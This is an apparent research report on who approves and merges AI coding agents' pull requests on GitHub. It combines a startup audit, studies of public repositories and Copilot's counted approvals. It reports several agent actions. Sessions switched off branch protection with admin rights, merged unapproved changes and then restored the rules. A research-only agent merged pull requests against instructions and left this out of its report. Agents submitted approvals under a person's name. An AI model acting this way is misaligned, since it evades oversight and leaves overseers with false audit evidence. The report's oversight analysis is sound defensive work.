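The author account can also affect whether an automated reviewer starts. EvHaus reported in *Automations “Pull request opened” never runs for Renovate/GitHub App PRs* that an automation meant to run on everyone's pull requests did not run on those from Renovate, a bot that updates dependencies. Cursor's support staff confirmed a fault in some setups where a GitHub App opens the pull request. A pull request that the automation was meant to approve then waits for a person, but if the automation was meant to look for vulnerabilities, a person may approve the pull request without realizing that the automation never ran.

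### The accounts that other vendors' agents use

Anthropic uses both kinds of author. Its coding agent, Claude Code, can run routines, which are saved instructions that start automatically. Commits and pull requests from routines appear under the user's GitHub account, according to Anthropic. Claude Tag, which lets people give Claude tasks in Slack, opens pull requests as the Claude GitHub App. It does this even for tasks given in private messages, where Claude otherwise works through the user's own accounts. Ruth therefore can't approve the tax fix if she uses a routine to make it, but GitHub's ordinary rule lets her approve it if she asks for it in Slack. Pull requests from a Slack channel link back to the conversation, so an auditor can at least find out who asked.

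According to Mistral's *GitHub repositories and permissions*, the company's web-based coding agent opens pull requests with a token that acts for the user, so the user's permissions limit what the agent can do. OpenAI's *Codex web* tells developers to connect a GitHub account so that Codex can create pull requests. Connecting an account does not determine who the pull request's author will be, as Claude Tag's private messages show, so a team should check the author on the first pull request Codex opens.

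An agent that uses a person's account may do more with it than open pull requests. According to Anthropic, when Claude Code fixes problems that reviewers raised, it can reply to them under the user's name, with a label identifying the reply as Claude Code's. In *Cursor GH app doesn't seem to have the correct permissions*, Cursor's support staff recommended giving an agent a developer's personal token because the built-in one couldn't write to pull requests. The agent's GitHub commands, possibly including approvals, then run under that developer's login.

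## Bashi AI: an audit of approvals that agents submitted under a person's name

Manji (2026), in *Who Approved This?*, measured how often agents submitted approvals through a developer's login at Bashi AI, a London startup where Manji is the technical lead. Between 3 and 16 October 2026, the company merged 263 pull requests into its main branch, excluding a bot's routine dependency updates. Every one had a valid approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of them, the only valid approval was one an agent had submitted through Manji's account.

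### Three people and their agents

Bashi AI makes software that reads a borrower's financial documents and drafts a memo for the analysts who decide whether to lend. Prospective clients asked how the company protected those documents, so it began preparing for a SOC 2 audit. In this type of audit, an independent accountant assesses a company's controls over its information systems against criteria from the American Institute of CPAs, or AICPA (Umesh, *AICPA seeks feedback on proposed SOC 2 criteria update*, 2026). The criterion for software changes, CC8.1, covers how a company authorizes, documents, tests, approves and implements them (quoted in Kirkpatrick, *SOC 2 Academy*, 2019).

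According to Manji, CC8.1 does not prescribe review by two people, but Bashi chose to offer an approval from a second account as its evidence. That choice fits how the audit firm Wolf & Company reads the guidance attached to the criteria in 2022. The firm's *Key Updates to Trust Services Criteria for SOC 2 Reports* says that nobody should be able to approve or test their own work.

The engineering team consists of Manji and two engineers, all of whom used agents. Manji ran many sessions of Claude Code at once, each a separate run of the agent with its own written brief. One session tracked the work and did the merges, while others wrote code. A "project-management" session reviewed the engineers' pull requests and submitted approvals. Manji's sessions used Manji's GitHub account, the engineers' sessions used theirs, and no agent had a bot identity. Manji's account had administrator rights,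 so a session using it could change the rules on the branch it was merging into.

Those rules covered the branches main and production, from which the company's software deploys automatically. Each pull request needed one approval from an account other than the author's and had to pass one required check. GitHub dismissed stale approvals.

Manji studied all 786 pull requests that the company merged between 21 July, when it created the repository, and 16 October. He associates 657 of them with agents. Of these, 229 have an explicit marker, such as a line in a commit naming an agent as co-author. The other 428 have no marker but were opened from Manji's account, and he infers that an agent session usually opened them. The inference looks sound, because he could check saved session transcripts for 342 of the 428, and they show that a session opened 330. Of the remaining 129 pull requests, 63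 came from a bot that updates dependencies, and 66 came from the engineers' accounts and have no marker. Agents may have helped with those 66 too.

Claude Code deletes transcripts after about 30 days, so Manji's transcripts begin on 14 September. They come only from Manji's machine. The study therefore covers what sessions did through Manji's account in the last month, but not what the engineers' agents did through the engineers' accounts.

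### The core gate property

An administrator who wants to know whether a rule has worked can't rely on the rule's current settings, because somebody may have switched it off for an hour last month. Bashi's GitHub plan did not give Manji access to the organization's audit log through the API. Manji instead took GitHub's records of reviews and tests and worked out, for each merge, whether it had the evidence that the rules were supposed to guarantee. A merge has what Manji calls the core gate property if it meets both of these conditions:

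1. Before the merge, an account other than the author's approved the head commit. This must be the reviewer's latest review before the merge, and nobody may have dismissed it.
2. The required check succeeded on that same head commit, and the run both started and finished before the merge. If the check ran several times, only the latest run that had started by then counts.

The second condition requires more than the tests having passed at some point. If someone reruns a check that had passed and the pull request is merged before the new run finishes, the merge lacks the property.

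One typical pull request with the property changed 922 lines. It came from an engineer's account, and its four commits of changes named an agent. A script then added a fifth commit by updating the branch from main. The other engineer's account approved this final revision, and the required check passed on it. Manji's account merged the same revision about 40 seconds later.

Pull request 1344 did not have the property. An engineer approved it on 14 October. Shortly afterwards, an agent merged another pull request into 1344's branch, which gave 1344 a new head commit. Nine seconds later, at 17:16:56, the agent merged 1344. The approval was for the old head commit, so the first condition was not met. The required check eventually passed on the new head commit, but it did not start until 17:27:29, more than ten minutes after the merge, so the second condition was not met either.

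Manji applied this test to every merge except the dependency bot's, and divided the results into three periods. During setup, administrators could merge without approval. During the transition, the team worked under the rule but sometimes switched it off. During the enforced period, the rule stayed on.

| Period and destination | Merges | Approval of the merged revision | Check passed on the merged revision | Both, before the merge |
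|---|---|---|---|---|
| Setup, to 27 September, all branches | 391 | 105 | 379 | 103 (26%) |
| Transition, 28 September to 2 October, all branches | 59 | 41 | 55 | 41 (69%) |
| Enforced, from 3 October, all branches | 273 | 267 | 267 | 267 (98%) |
| Enforced, from 3 October, main only | 263 | 263 | 263 | 263 (100%) |

During setup, 264 of the 391 merges had no approval from a second account, and another 22 had one only for an earlier revision. Problems with tests were rare.

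The perfect result for main is unsurprising, because with both rules on and administrators bound by them, GitHub should have blocked every merge that lacked the property. The calculation is more useful for finding merges that the rules never covered, or that happened while somebody had switched them off. Checking all 786 pull requests took about a thousand read-only requests to GitHub, so a team could run the calculation every week. It can't detect an approval that a person's agent submitted under that person's name, because it uses the same account names that GitHub does.

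### Whose decision an approval records

Manji's sessions opened 185 of the 263 pull requests, all under Manji's account. GitHub doesn't let an account approve its own pull requests, so an engineer's account had to approve these. The engineers' accounts opened the other 78. Another engineer's account approved seven of them, and Manji's account gave the only valid approval on the remaining 71.

From 28 September, Manji's account approved 86 pull requests that the dependency bot had not opened, and an agent session submitted the approval on every one. Manji identified these by searching the session transcripts for approval commands and matching each command to the next approval GitHub recorded. He checked a random sample of 15 matches by hand and found all 15 correct. Manji's account also made 317 of the 332 merges in this phase, and Manji found signs of a session or an agent's script behind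 all but seven of them.

Manji had intended the process to work this way. The project-management session read an engineer's pull request, confirmed that the tests had passed on the current revision, and approved it. About two thirds of the approval commands ran a script that approved only if every test had passed. Because GitHub already required the main tests to pass, this condition added little to the approval's value as evidence. Any independent scrutiny had to come from the session's reading of the code or from Manji.

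Manji made some of the decisions and had a session relay them, and left others to sessions with instructions to review the code adversarially, but kept no record of which were which. Nobody can now establish who decided to approve each of the 71 merges, and some may rest on a careful decision by Manji. It would be a mistake either to report them as 71 changes that no second person had considered or to show them to an auditor as proof that a second person had.

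On 57 of the 71, the engineer's commits also carried an agent's marker. An agent had at least helped to make the change and another agent had submitted the approval, but GitHub's record looked the same as for a review between two colleagues.

The other 192 merges can't be treated as a sample of purely human review, because Manji had no transcripts from the engineers' machines and couldn't check who submitted their approvals. One engineer also reported using agents to draft reviews. There is direct evidence of agents submitting approvals only for the first group of merges.

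None of GitHub's own safeguards prevents such approvals. The rule that a requester's approval doesn't count applies to Copilot, and GitHub blocked one Cursor bot's approval of another's work only because both used the same account. At Bashi, the pull request and its approval came from two different human accounts, each with write permission, so GitHub had no basis for blocking the approval.

Shared logins are common enough for this to matter beyond Bashi. In a January 2026 survey of 228 IT and security professionals, 31% said their organizations let agents operate under a human user's identity and 43% said they used shared service accounts, according to the Cloud Security Alliance's *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026). Only 36% gave an agent its own dedicated identity, according to Help Net Security's *Who owns AI agent access?* (2026).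 Respondents could choose several answers. The figures give only a rough idea of how many development teams are in Bashi's position, because the survey covered all kinds of agents and Aembit, which sells identity management for agents, paid for it.

### Agents with access to the rules

At 12:59 on 25 September, a session extended Bashi's approval rule to administrators. At 14:03 another session reversed the change. That session and its subagents then merged nine pull requests using administrator rights, and the session restored the rule at 16:19. Nobody had approved any of the ten pull requests that the company merged that day.

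The transition period began three days later, and 18 of its 59 merges lacked the core gate property. On 29 September a script reduced the number of required approvals to zero, merged one pull request and restored the number ten seconds later. From 30 September the team was fixing a security problem under a recorded emergency change. Scripts repeatedly exempted administrators from the rule, merged a pull request and ended the exemption.

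Manji classifies 17 of the 18 merges as violations of the company's own control, made under deliberate exceptions. The other merge went into a branch that the control did not cover. Thirteen of the 17 received approval afterwards and four never did. This could matter in an audit because CC8.1 allows for emergency changes. Manji expects an auditor to treat late approval under a recorded emergency procedure differently from no approval at all.

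A session made each change to branch protection in the transcripts. As with the approvals, this doesn't show that the session decided on the change. But an agent could make one in seconds, and an administrator who checked the settings page a minute later would have seen nothing wrong.

The remedy is to keep administrator rights away from any credential that an agent uses. Companies can let someone edit protection rules without making that person a full administrator, as announced in GitHub's *Manage branch protection rules with a new permission* (2023). For GitHub Apps, GitHub lists changes to branch protection under a separate "administration" permission, which an agent doesn't need to write code or open pull requests. Even without creating a bot identity, Manji could have given the sessions a personal access token that excluded administration. The sessions could still have used that token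 to approve pull requests in Manji's name, but not to suspend the rule.

Bashi also tried to control its agents with instructions, with limited success. On 19 August an agent assigned only to do research and explicitly told to take no action merged two pull requests and opened a replacement for a third. The agent did not mention this in its report, and the company learned of it from a routine query. The team wrote corrections for mistakes like this into files for later sessions to read. Of 45 standing corrections between 21 September and 8 October, a technical mechanism fully enforced three and partly enforced seven. The other 35 were only text and had no effect on a session that did not receive the file. A language model helped Manji sort the corrections into these groups and nobody repeated the classification, so the exact split is less certain than the counts of merges.

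### Four merges that a script recorded as passing

While enforcement was off on 1 October, only the merge script checked the test results. One test depended on the date and was failing that day, on main as well as on the pull requests. After someone or something reran a failed job, the script looked at each pull request's combined status instead of the result of the required check on its head commit. It treated the tests as passed and merged four pull requests. The company's change log recorded all four as passing, but the required check had failed on three, and on the fourth no run had started before the merge.

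Bashi changed the script to look up the required check by name on the head commit and merge only if that run succeeded. Once the team had switched branch protection back on, GitHub would also block a merge whose required check had failed, even if the script made the same mistake again.

This incident makes the change log a less reliable source. Manji used the log and the transcripts to date the changes to the protection settings, although agents had helped write the log and it had been wrong about these four merges. He used only GitHub's records for the core gate property.

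### Seven merges in 58 seconds

Pull request 1344 was one of eight that restyled the product's web pages. Agents had built them as a stack, where the first pull request targets main and each later one targets the previous one's branch. Stacks let reviewers read a large change in small parts. One engineer approved all eight between 17:05 and 17:15 on 14 October, with a written review for each.

The session in charge of merging planned to combine the stack from the top down and then merge the result into main. At 17:16:43 it started a single command that merged the upper seven pull requests in sequence, each into the branch below, over 58 seconds. Each merge changed the head commit of the next pull request, so when the command reached that pull request, its approval was stale and the tests had not run on its new revision. Only the first of the seven merges, at the top of the stack, had the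 core gate property. The tests on the other six started about 8 to 11 minutes after the merges.

GitHub blocked none of this because the seven pull requests targeted working branches, and Bashi's rules covered only main and production. The rules did apply to the remaining pull request, which targeted main and by then contained the whole change of 1,325 lines in 56 files. GitHub dismissed its earlier approval because its content had changed. The engineer approved the new revision at 17:51:59, the required check passed on it, and the pull request was merged into main at 18:06:44.

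Manji does not count the seven merges as violations, because no untested or unapproved revision reached main and Bashi had meant to check only the combined change. The merges still leave two problems for later readers of the history. GitHub lists all seven as merges by the technical lead, and six have approvals for outdated revisions. The final approval also covers 1,325 lines that the engineer had already reviewed in eight parts, so the record can't show whether the engineer read the whole as closely the second time.

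A company that wants evidence for every merge can extend its rules to the working branches or use a newer GitHub feature, stacked pull requests. In an ordinary chain of pull requests, protection rules and tests often apply only to the bottom one, according to GitHub's *About stacked pull requests*. The same page recommends stacks for agents that complete one task and then start another that builds on it. If a team registers the chain as a stack, every pull request in it has to meet the rules of the branch where the stack will finally land, according to GitHub's *Stacked pull requests*. At Bashi, that branch would have been main.

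Registered stacks also merge from the bottom up. According to GitHub's *Merging stacked pull requests*, a pull request can merge only together with everything below it, and only if everything below it has approval and passing tests. An agent that followed this procedure couldn't have merged the stack from the top down, as Bashi's did. The feature already existed at the time of the incident, since GitHub released it as a public preview on 30 July 2026, according to Private DevOps' *GitHub stacked pull requests public preview*. Bashi's chain evidently wasn't a registered stack, because nothing blocked the seven merges.

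The feature protects only chains of pull requests that somebody has registered as a stack, and targeting one pull request at another's branch doesn't register them. According to GitHub's *FAQ*, a developer has to create the stack through GitHub's website or command-line tool, or link existing pull requests into one, and can later dissolve it into ordinary pull requests. A team that relies on registered stacks has to make sure its agents use them, and an instruction alone may not achieve that, judging by the 35 corrections that existed only as text. A rule on the working branches doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation, as long as the agent can't edit the rule.

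### What the two engineers read

Two days after the study period ended, Manji asked both engineers, called E1 and E2, how they reviewed agents' work. E1 gave themselves 3 out of 5 for having read and understood every changed line, and E2 gave themselves 4. E1 uses review agents that read the changes, run the tests and draft the review. E1 then looks at their findings and the exact text that will appear under E1's name, and decides whether to post it. By this description, E1's approvals differ from the ones sent through Manji's account because a person is known to have made each decision, even if they had not read every line.

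Neither engineer could always tell whether a colleague or an agent had prepared a pull request. E1 rated this knowledge 2 out of 5, and E2 rated it 3. E1 said knowing makes no difference, because E1 uses agents to review agents' work anyway and then tests their findings on real material.

E1 and E2 both said that review had been useful when they tested a change against something outside the diff. E1 ran the tests for one agent-built pull request five times, and a test that had passed in the required check failed in three of the runs. The team fixed it before merging. E2 gave the example of trying boundary values, and said that review added little when E2 only read the diff, "like a model would". If they are right, a team that wants more from its human reviewers should give them data and time to run the program, and worry less about whether they have read every line.

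E1 also found little value in approving a pull request again when its branch had only been brought up to date. Bashi's setting for stale approvals caused many of these repeat approvals. In the last 19 days of the study, GitHub dismissed 106 approvals: 29 after a person or script merged main into the branch, 51 after a rewrite of the branch's history, and 26 after new commits.

On 16 October, E1 approved two agent-built pull requests "with one precondition", a fix for a figure that the program would otherwise have accepted as valid. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and Manji's account merged both pull requests without the fix. A reviewer who wants a change before the merge should select "Request changes", because neither GitHub nor a merge script acts on conditions written in an approval.

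Both people were answering their own manager, who could easily tell who had said what, so they may have described the process more favorably than they would have to an outsider. Some reviewers did object, and the share of pull requests on which a reviewer requested changes rose from 2.7% during setup to 5.2% afterwards. But GitHub's records can't show whether a reviewer who found nothing wrong had read carefully.

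### What an auditor could conclude

Manji expects a SOC 2 auditor to examine the changes that reached production. By 16 October, 43 of the 71 merges that depended on an agent's approval had done so. An auditor shown only GitHub's records would probably conclude that the technical lead had approved all 43. Manji proposes to disclose in the company's description of its system that agents submitted the approvals, and to record which person makes each future decision. No auditor has yet assessed this evidence or the proposal.

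Umesh reports that the AICPA has published a draft revision of the criteria, with new guidance on AI governance and on risks from automated decisions, and will accept comments until 15 January 2027. If the AICPA approves it, the revision will apply to audits that start on or after 31 December 2027. Bashi's first audit may well take place under the present criteria, which predate coding agents, so the company will have to persuade its auditor that its interpretation of the approvals is correct.

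### What Bashi has tried and what it proposes

Manji ends with a checklist of eight measures for teams whose agents work through a platform such as GitHub. Bashi regularly used only one of them during the study.

| Measure | Status at Bashi | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Give each kind of agent its own identity, require approval from a code owner who is a person, and let only people change protection settings | Planned, untested | Agents' approvals under Manji's name, and agents switching off the rules |
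| Require someone other than the latest pusher to approve the latest push | Planned, untested | Late changes that only their author has seen |
| Put the session's identifier in every review and merge message | Planned, untested | No link between an approval and the session behind it |
| Decide which branches the rules cover, and protect working branches if their merges need evidence | Planned, untested | The seven merges on 14 October |
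| Make merge scripts read the required check on the head commit | In use | The four merges that the script wrongly recorded as passing |
| Calculate the core gate property regularly, for each branch | Done once, for the study | Merges that the rules missed |
| Log each change to the protection settings, with its author and reason, and keep a history of what the required check tests | Proposed | No reliable history of the rules |
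| Ask reviewers from time to time what they read and what they leave to tools | Proposed | Approvals that don't show what the reviewer did |

Separate identities for agents would not be enough alone, because the GitHub permission that lets an app open pull requests also lets it submit reviews, so Manji pairs them with a list of code owners that contains only people. Session identifiers and notes that Manji agreed are not independent evidence when the agent writes them itself. Manji proposes that the person approve directly, from an account that no agent can use.

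The first measure would also let the person directing an agent approve its pull requests, a gap that exists with any bot author. If a bot had opened the 185 pull requests that Manji's sessions opened under Manji's account, and Manji were a code owner, Manji could have approved all of them alone. Requiring approval from someone other than the last pusher would not prevent this, since the bot would have pushed last. Bashi would need to require a second approval, or have a firm agreement that whoever directs an agent leaves the approval to someone else.

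Three days after the study's cutoff, Bashi had made few changes. Its agents still worked through Manji's account, its working branches had no protection, and the rule about the latest push was off. The team had prepared its tests for a merge queue but hadn't switched the queue on. According to GitHub, a merge queue tests each approved pull request with the latest version of main and the changes ahead of it in line. This removes the need for a script that updates each branch and waits. Manji planned to adopt the first four measures before the auditor arrived.

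## Public repositories: who reviews and merges agents' pull requests

Researchers who study public repositories have data on far more pull requests than Manji did, but they have no session transcripts, only GitHub's record of which accounts opened, reviewed and merged each pull request.

Most of these studies draw on AIDev, a public collection of more than 930,000 pull requests by coding agents. They generally use a subset of about 33,600 from repositories with more than 100 stars, which are users' bookmarks and a rough sign of popularity. Agents opened the pull requests in this subset between December 2024 and July 2025, and OpenAI's Codex accounts for about two thirds of them. Several of the studies below share these pull requests, so agreement between their findings is weak confirmation. Practice has also changed since the pull requests were opened.

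*For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (Russo, 2026) reports that Copilot and Devin opened their pull requests from bot accounts, while Codex, Cursor and Claude Code used the account of the developer who launched them. The AIDev collection labels each pull request with the agent that wrote it. If an agent leaves no trace, its pull requests are missing from AIDev and may end up in the "human" group that researchers compare agents' pull requests with.

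### How many pull requests anyone reviewed

*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski et al., 2026) examines reviews of 33,596 of AIDev's pull requests. Of these, 61.4% had no review comments, 22.7% had review comments only from AI agents, and 15.9% had visible human involvement in the review.

These figures understate human approval because Duma and colleagues count a pull request without comments as unreviewed. If Daniel had approved Ruth's tax fix without commenting, they would have included it in the 61.4%.

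The low share of human participation also reflects the repositories more than the agents. Duma and colleagues compared 9,616 pull requests by agents with 5,574 by people in the same repositories, and found that a person had visibly taken part in 30.1% of the agents' pull requests and 30.8% of the people's. But about 26% of people's comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, compared with under 2% on pull requests by people. They do not separate the person who asked the agent for the pull request from other people, so when that person tells Copilot to fix a test, it counts as human participation.

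More recent data suggest that people now review much more of what agents write. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) uses the full history of a sample of public repositories with at least ten stars and some pull requests by agents, identified by account. In mid-2025, more than half of the agents' merged pull requests had no human review. By February 2026 the share had fallen to about 12%, close to the 14% for pull requests by people.

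### Whether the requester counts as a second person

Much of that new reviewing seems to be done by the people who asked for the changes. Agarwal and colleagues sorted merged pull requests by who took part in the review. The table shows averages across projects for the whole period, so its first row is higher than the figures for February 2026.

| People who took part in the review | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
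|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the person who invoked the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One person other than the author | 4.6% | 18.7% |
| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

If the person who requested the work counts as the author and the agent as a tool, a second person took part in about 25% of the agents' pull requests and 48% of other pull requests. If the agent counts as the author, the requester counts as a second person, and the agents' figure rises to about 65%. Agarwal and colleagues consider both readings defensible, and both are defensible under SLSA's two-party rule. The 25% figure is more useful for a team that wants protection against one person's mistake, because it excludes requesters who only checked work they had asked for themselves.

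Yoshioka, Monno and colleagues (2026), in *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful*, found that the account that opened the pull request also merged it for 77.5% of merged pull requests by agents and 57.6% of those by people. They used the AIDev dataset and 6,618 pull requests by people. The high figure for agents is unsurprising because Codex, which works under the developer's account, supplies most of the sample. It doesn't mean that nobody else approved the pull requests, since developers also merge their own pull requests after a colleague has approved them.

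### Who merged, and who decided

In *Collaborator or Assistant?*, Chung and Hassan (2026) sorted 29,585 of AIDev's pull requests by initiator and approver. They defined the initiator as the account behind the first commit and the approver as the account that merged the pull request, whether or not that account had submitted an approving review. They classified an account as an agent if GitHub listed it as a bot or its name contained a word such as "copilot" or "codex", and as human otherwise.

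By this method, agents initiated at least 96% of the pull requests from Copilot, Devin and Cursor, while people initiated at least 95.6% of those from Codex and Claude Code. All of these are agents' pull requests, so the difference probably reflects whose name each product puts on its commits more than who did the work.

Accounts classified as agents merged only 54 pull requests, or 0.24% of all merges. A person had reviewed 33 of these before the merge, and the other 21 had no recorded review. GitHub's record looks the same whether a person switched on automatic merging or an agent chose to merge, so Chung and Hassan treat the 21 as an upper limit on merges that agents decided for themselves.

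That limit applies only to bot accounts. When an agent runs a merge command under a developer's login, as agents routinely did at Bashi, this method counts the merge as human. GitHub records which account merged the pull request, but has no field for whether a person made the decision or who that person was.

Chung and Hassan also report that 90.3% of Copilot's pull requests entered a review phase, while 76.5% of Codex's ended without one. But a request for review is enough to start that phase, and Copilot sends one whenever it finishes a task, which may partly explain the 90.3%. They also left out 42% of Copilot's pull requests, mostly because their data cut long histories short.

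For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) took 11,048 closed pull requests from AIDev, all in repositories with at least 500 stars, and inspected 364 merged ones by hand, including their discussions. In 15.4%, a reviewer either added commits or gave feedback that the agent acted on. They saw neither in 79.1%. They could not classify the remaining 5.5% (20 pull requests) because the evidence was missing or ambiguous.

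Their abstract describes those 20 as having "no visible interaction trace", so readers could easily mistake 5.5% for the share of agents' changes that are merged without anyone reading them. The 79.1% could also include many unread changes, along with others that a careful reviewer read and found nothing wrong with. It is also unclear which pull requests the sample represents. Peralta and colleagues meant to exclude any without human comments before sampling, but their filter removed only 11%. That is hard to reconcile with Duma and colleagues' finding of visible human participation in just 16% of the AIDev pull requests they studied.

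### AI reviewers on AI-written changes

In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) used a much larger collection of public GitHub activity, from January 2024 to April 2026. They identified agents by text that the products insert, such as a co-author line, or by accounts that the vendors control. They did not accept a branch name beginning with "codex/" as enough evidence, since anyone can choose one. These criteria removed 38% of the candidates and left about 2.8 million pull requests.

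An AI product had reviewed 248,641 of the pull requests, or 8.8%. The product that wrote the change reviewed 208,145 of them, and a different product reviewed 45,269, with some reviewed by both. In Duma and colleagues' dataset, about 35% of pull requests had some AI review. The higher share may mean that AI review is more common in popular repositories, but the two teams also detected it differently.

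Selvanayagam and Ghaleb did not collect human reviews, so people may also have reviewed the pull requests that an AI reviewed. Copilot was the most frequent AI reviewer of pull requests written by other products. Its reviews could not yet count toward required approvals.

Some AI reviews appear under a person's name. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) found such reviews in the open-source project crewAI. A maintainer's account had commented on 220 of 283 pull requests by agents with a text that began "This review was made by a crew of AI Agents". On 162 of those 220, this was the only comment from anyone but the pull request's author. Without that opening line, a researcher would have thought a person wrote the comments.

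### What reviewers say they require

Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Plausible Is Not Enough*, surveyed 239 practitioners in 31 countries, asking each matching questions about pull requests written by people and by AI. The researchers recruited respondents by emailing developers from AIDev's repositories and other open-source projects and by advertising on LinkedIn, so they can't calculate a response rate. About 78% of respondents had reviewed at least ten AI-written pull requests.

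Most respondents (61.1%) said they require more evidence before approving an AI-written change. If they could not verify part of a pull request in time, 43.9% would block approval when an AI wrote it, compared with 19.4% when a person did. For AI-written code, 55.2% said they are most often satisfied by working through the critical cases in their heads, compared with 28.5% for code written by people. They relied less on test coverage for AI-written code. They were twice as likely to pause a review of an AI-written change because they couldn't tell who was responsible for it (29.3%, compared with 14.6% for a person's change).

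These are self-reports, and nobody checked them against the respondents' actual reviews. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment by Singh and colleagues in which 385 developers decided whether to accept a code revision. Labeling the revision as human or AI work made no statistically supported difference.

The survey also included code reviewers, but many agents' pull requests never reach a reviewer. Russo found that 57.7% of the merged agent pull requests in AIDev were merged within six minutes of opening. A reviewer's standards, however strict, have no effect on a change that someone else merges before the reviewer sees it.

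### How often required approvals bind

To count how often a required approval holds up a merge that would otherwise have gone ahead, a researcher needs to know which rules applied to the branch at the time. No study of public repositories seems to have recorded branch protection settings alongside outcomes. Manji recorded both, but for one company. Chung and Hassan point out that AIDev doesn't include the settings and that GitHub's API returns protection rules only to users with administrator access.

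If AIDev's review records are complete, more than 60% of its merges went ahead without any approval. Russo found that 24.2% of AIDev's pull requests, or about 8,100, had at least one formal review, the kind of record that an approval creates. Chung and Hassan's percentages imply about 22,500 merges. The 60% figure is a minimum because it counts every reviewed pull request as merged. For the merges without approval, either no rule required one or somebody bypassed the rule. Many may have come from developers running Codex on their own projects, with no colleague to ask.

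Qi and colleagues come closest to showing the effect of approval. They compared 1,059 pull requests by agents, almost all from Devin, with 953 by people in the same five repositories in the first half of 2025.

| | Agents' pull requests | People's pull requests |
|---|---|---|
| An account other than the author's approved | 35% | 53% |
| Merged, if approved | 95% | 96% |
| Merged, if not approved | 12% | 61% |

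These figures imply that about a fifth of the agents' merges and more than a third of the people's had no approval from another account. The 12% is probably low because a bot's pull request usually waits until somebody decides to merge it, while a person can merge their own. A rule holding the agents back is a less likely explanation. In Airbyte's repository, human authors merged 136 of their 145 unapproved pull requests themselves, so any approval rule there either did not cover those merges or let the authors bypass it. Only 8 of the agents' 97 unapproved pull requests there were merged.

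The 35% also does not measure how often someone other than the requester approved a pull request. Devin's bot is the author of its pull requests, so Qi and colleagues' figure would include approvals by the person who asked Devin for the change. Russo could not identify that person for 81% of Devin's pull requests.

Most of the ag pull requests merged in AIDev did not need approval first. Where an approval did come first, the data don't show whether a rule required it or the team would have reviewed the change anyway. Local practice matters. Russo estimates that 78% of the variation in whether an agent's pull request draws any review or comment lies between repositories, after allowing for the change, the agent and the repository's visible features. Of the 316 repositories that Russo checked, only seven had a stated policy on agents' contributions in force when an agent opened a pull request.

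Researchers could learn more from rulesets, since a public repository's active rulesets are visible to anyone. A study could save them daily and compare them with each day's merges, but it would miss the older branch protection rules and brief changes like the ten-second one at Bashi.

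## Copilot code review: an automated reviewer whose approval can count

Copilot code review, GitHub's automated reviewer, reviewed many of the agents' pull requests in those public repositories, but none of its reviews could count toward required approvals at the time. Since 1 September 2026, administrators have been able to let it submit approvals that count. If they do, a change written by Copilot's cloud agent can apparently enter a protected branch with only one person involved, the developer who asked for it.

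### When GitHub counts an approval from software

A machine user with write permission can give an approval that counts, just as a colleague can. It is less clear whether approvals from GitHub Apps count. According to *Why use an extra check?*, part of the documentation for Extra CODEOWNERS, a tool for checking apps' approvals, GitHub's public documentation does not promise that a third-party app's approval will count. Teams rely on such approvals anyway, and Cursor's support staff recommended them to a customer. The Extra CODEOWNERS documentation recommends testing the behavior in a disposable repository.

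GitHub has a setting for GitHub Actions, its service for running tests and other automated jobs. Developers describe each job in a workflow file in the repository, and GitHub gives the job a temporary token called GITHUB_TOKEN. With the right permissions, the job can use this token to approve a pull request. Ruth could therefore write a job that approves her tax fix. The ban on self-approval wouldn't stop it because the approval would come from a bot identity.

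In January 2022, GitHub added a setting that lets organizations stop GitHub Actions from approving pull requests, explaining that a user could otherwise merge a change that no other user had reviewed (GitHub, 2022). GitHub left these approvals on by default to avoid breaking existing automation, so organizations had to turn them off. In May, it extended the setting to cover creating pull requests (GitHub, 2022). The setting is now called "Allow GitHub Actions to create and approve pull requests", and it is off by default in new organizations. Administrators of older organizations may need to check which default they have.

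A single GitHub Actions setting controls whether jobs can open and approve pull requests, so a team that wants a nightly job to open them must also allow jobs to approve them. The setting applies only to GITHUB_TOKEN, so it doesn't stop a job from approving with a user's personal access token. Making GITHUB_TOKEN read-only by default doesn't replace the setting, because anyone with write access can raise the token's permissions by editing the workflow file.

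### From advice to a counted approval

Before September, Copilot code review could comment on a change and suggest corrections, but Microsoft's *Using Copilot as a reviewer in GitHub.com* told developers to rely on people for the final sign-off. The pull request page could mislead developers because, as GitHub explained in July 2026, it grouped any approvals by Copilot with approvals that counted, although Copilot's did not count.

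Each Copilot review now includes an approval assessment, which indicates whether Copilot considers the pull request ready to approve. The assessment does not affect the merge gate. If administrators have turned approvals on, Copilot can also submit an approving review, which counts "the same way a teammate's approval would".

Approvals are off by default, and GitHub lets administrators control them at three levels:

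| Level | What administrators can choose |
|---|---|
| Enterprise | Keep approvals off everywhere, or let each organization decide |
| Organization | Turn them on or off for all repositories, turn them on for some, or let repository administrators decide |
| Repository | Turn them on or off, and choose the file paths that Copilot may approve |

Copilot's approval can count toward those needed to merge a pull request, but Copilot apparently can't block a merge. Its reviews are ordinary comments by default. GitHub describes how administrators can allow approvals but mentions no such option for "Request changes", the type of review that blocks a merge. If Copilot finds a serious error in Ruth's tax fix and withholds its approval, Daniel can still approve the fix and Ruth can merge it.

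The file path limit lets a team allow Copilot to approve documentation, for example, while keeping billing code for people. GitHub says in its announcement that administrators choose which paths Copilot may approve, but in its instructions for users it says they choose which of Copilot's approvals count. If the instructions are accurate, an auditor could find a Copilot approval on a pull request where it had no effect. GitHub doesn't explain in either place what happens when one pull request changes both an allowed file and a forbidden one. A team should test this before relying on the limit, because an agent can easily edit a help page and the billing code in one change.

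GitHub dismisses Copilot's approval when somebody pushes new commits. The announcement compares this with how GitHub treats a human reviewer's approval, but GitHub dismisses human approvals only where stale-approval dismissal is on, and the announcement mentions no such condition for Copilot. In a repository with that option off, a late commit from Ruth would dismiss Copilot's approval but not Daniel's.

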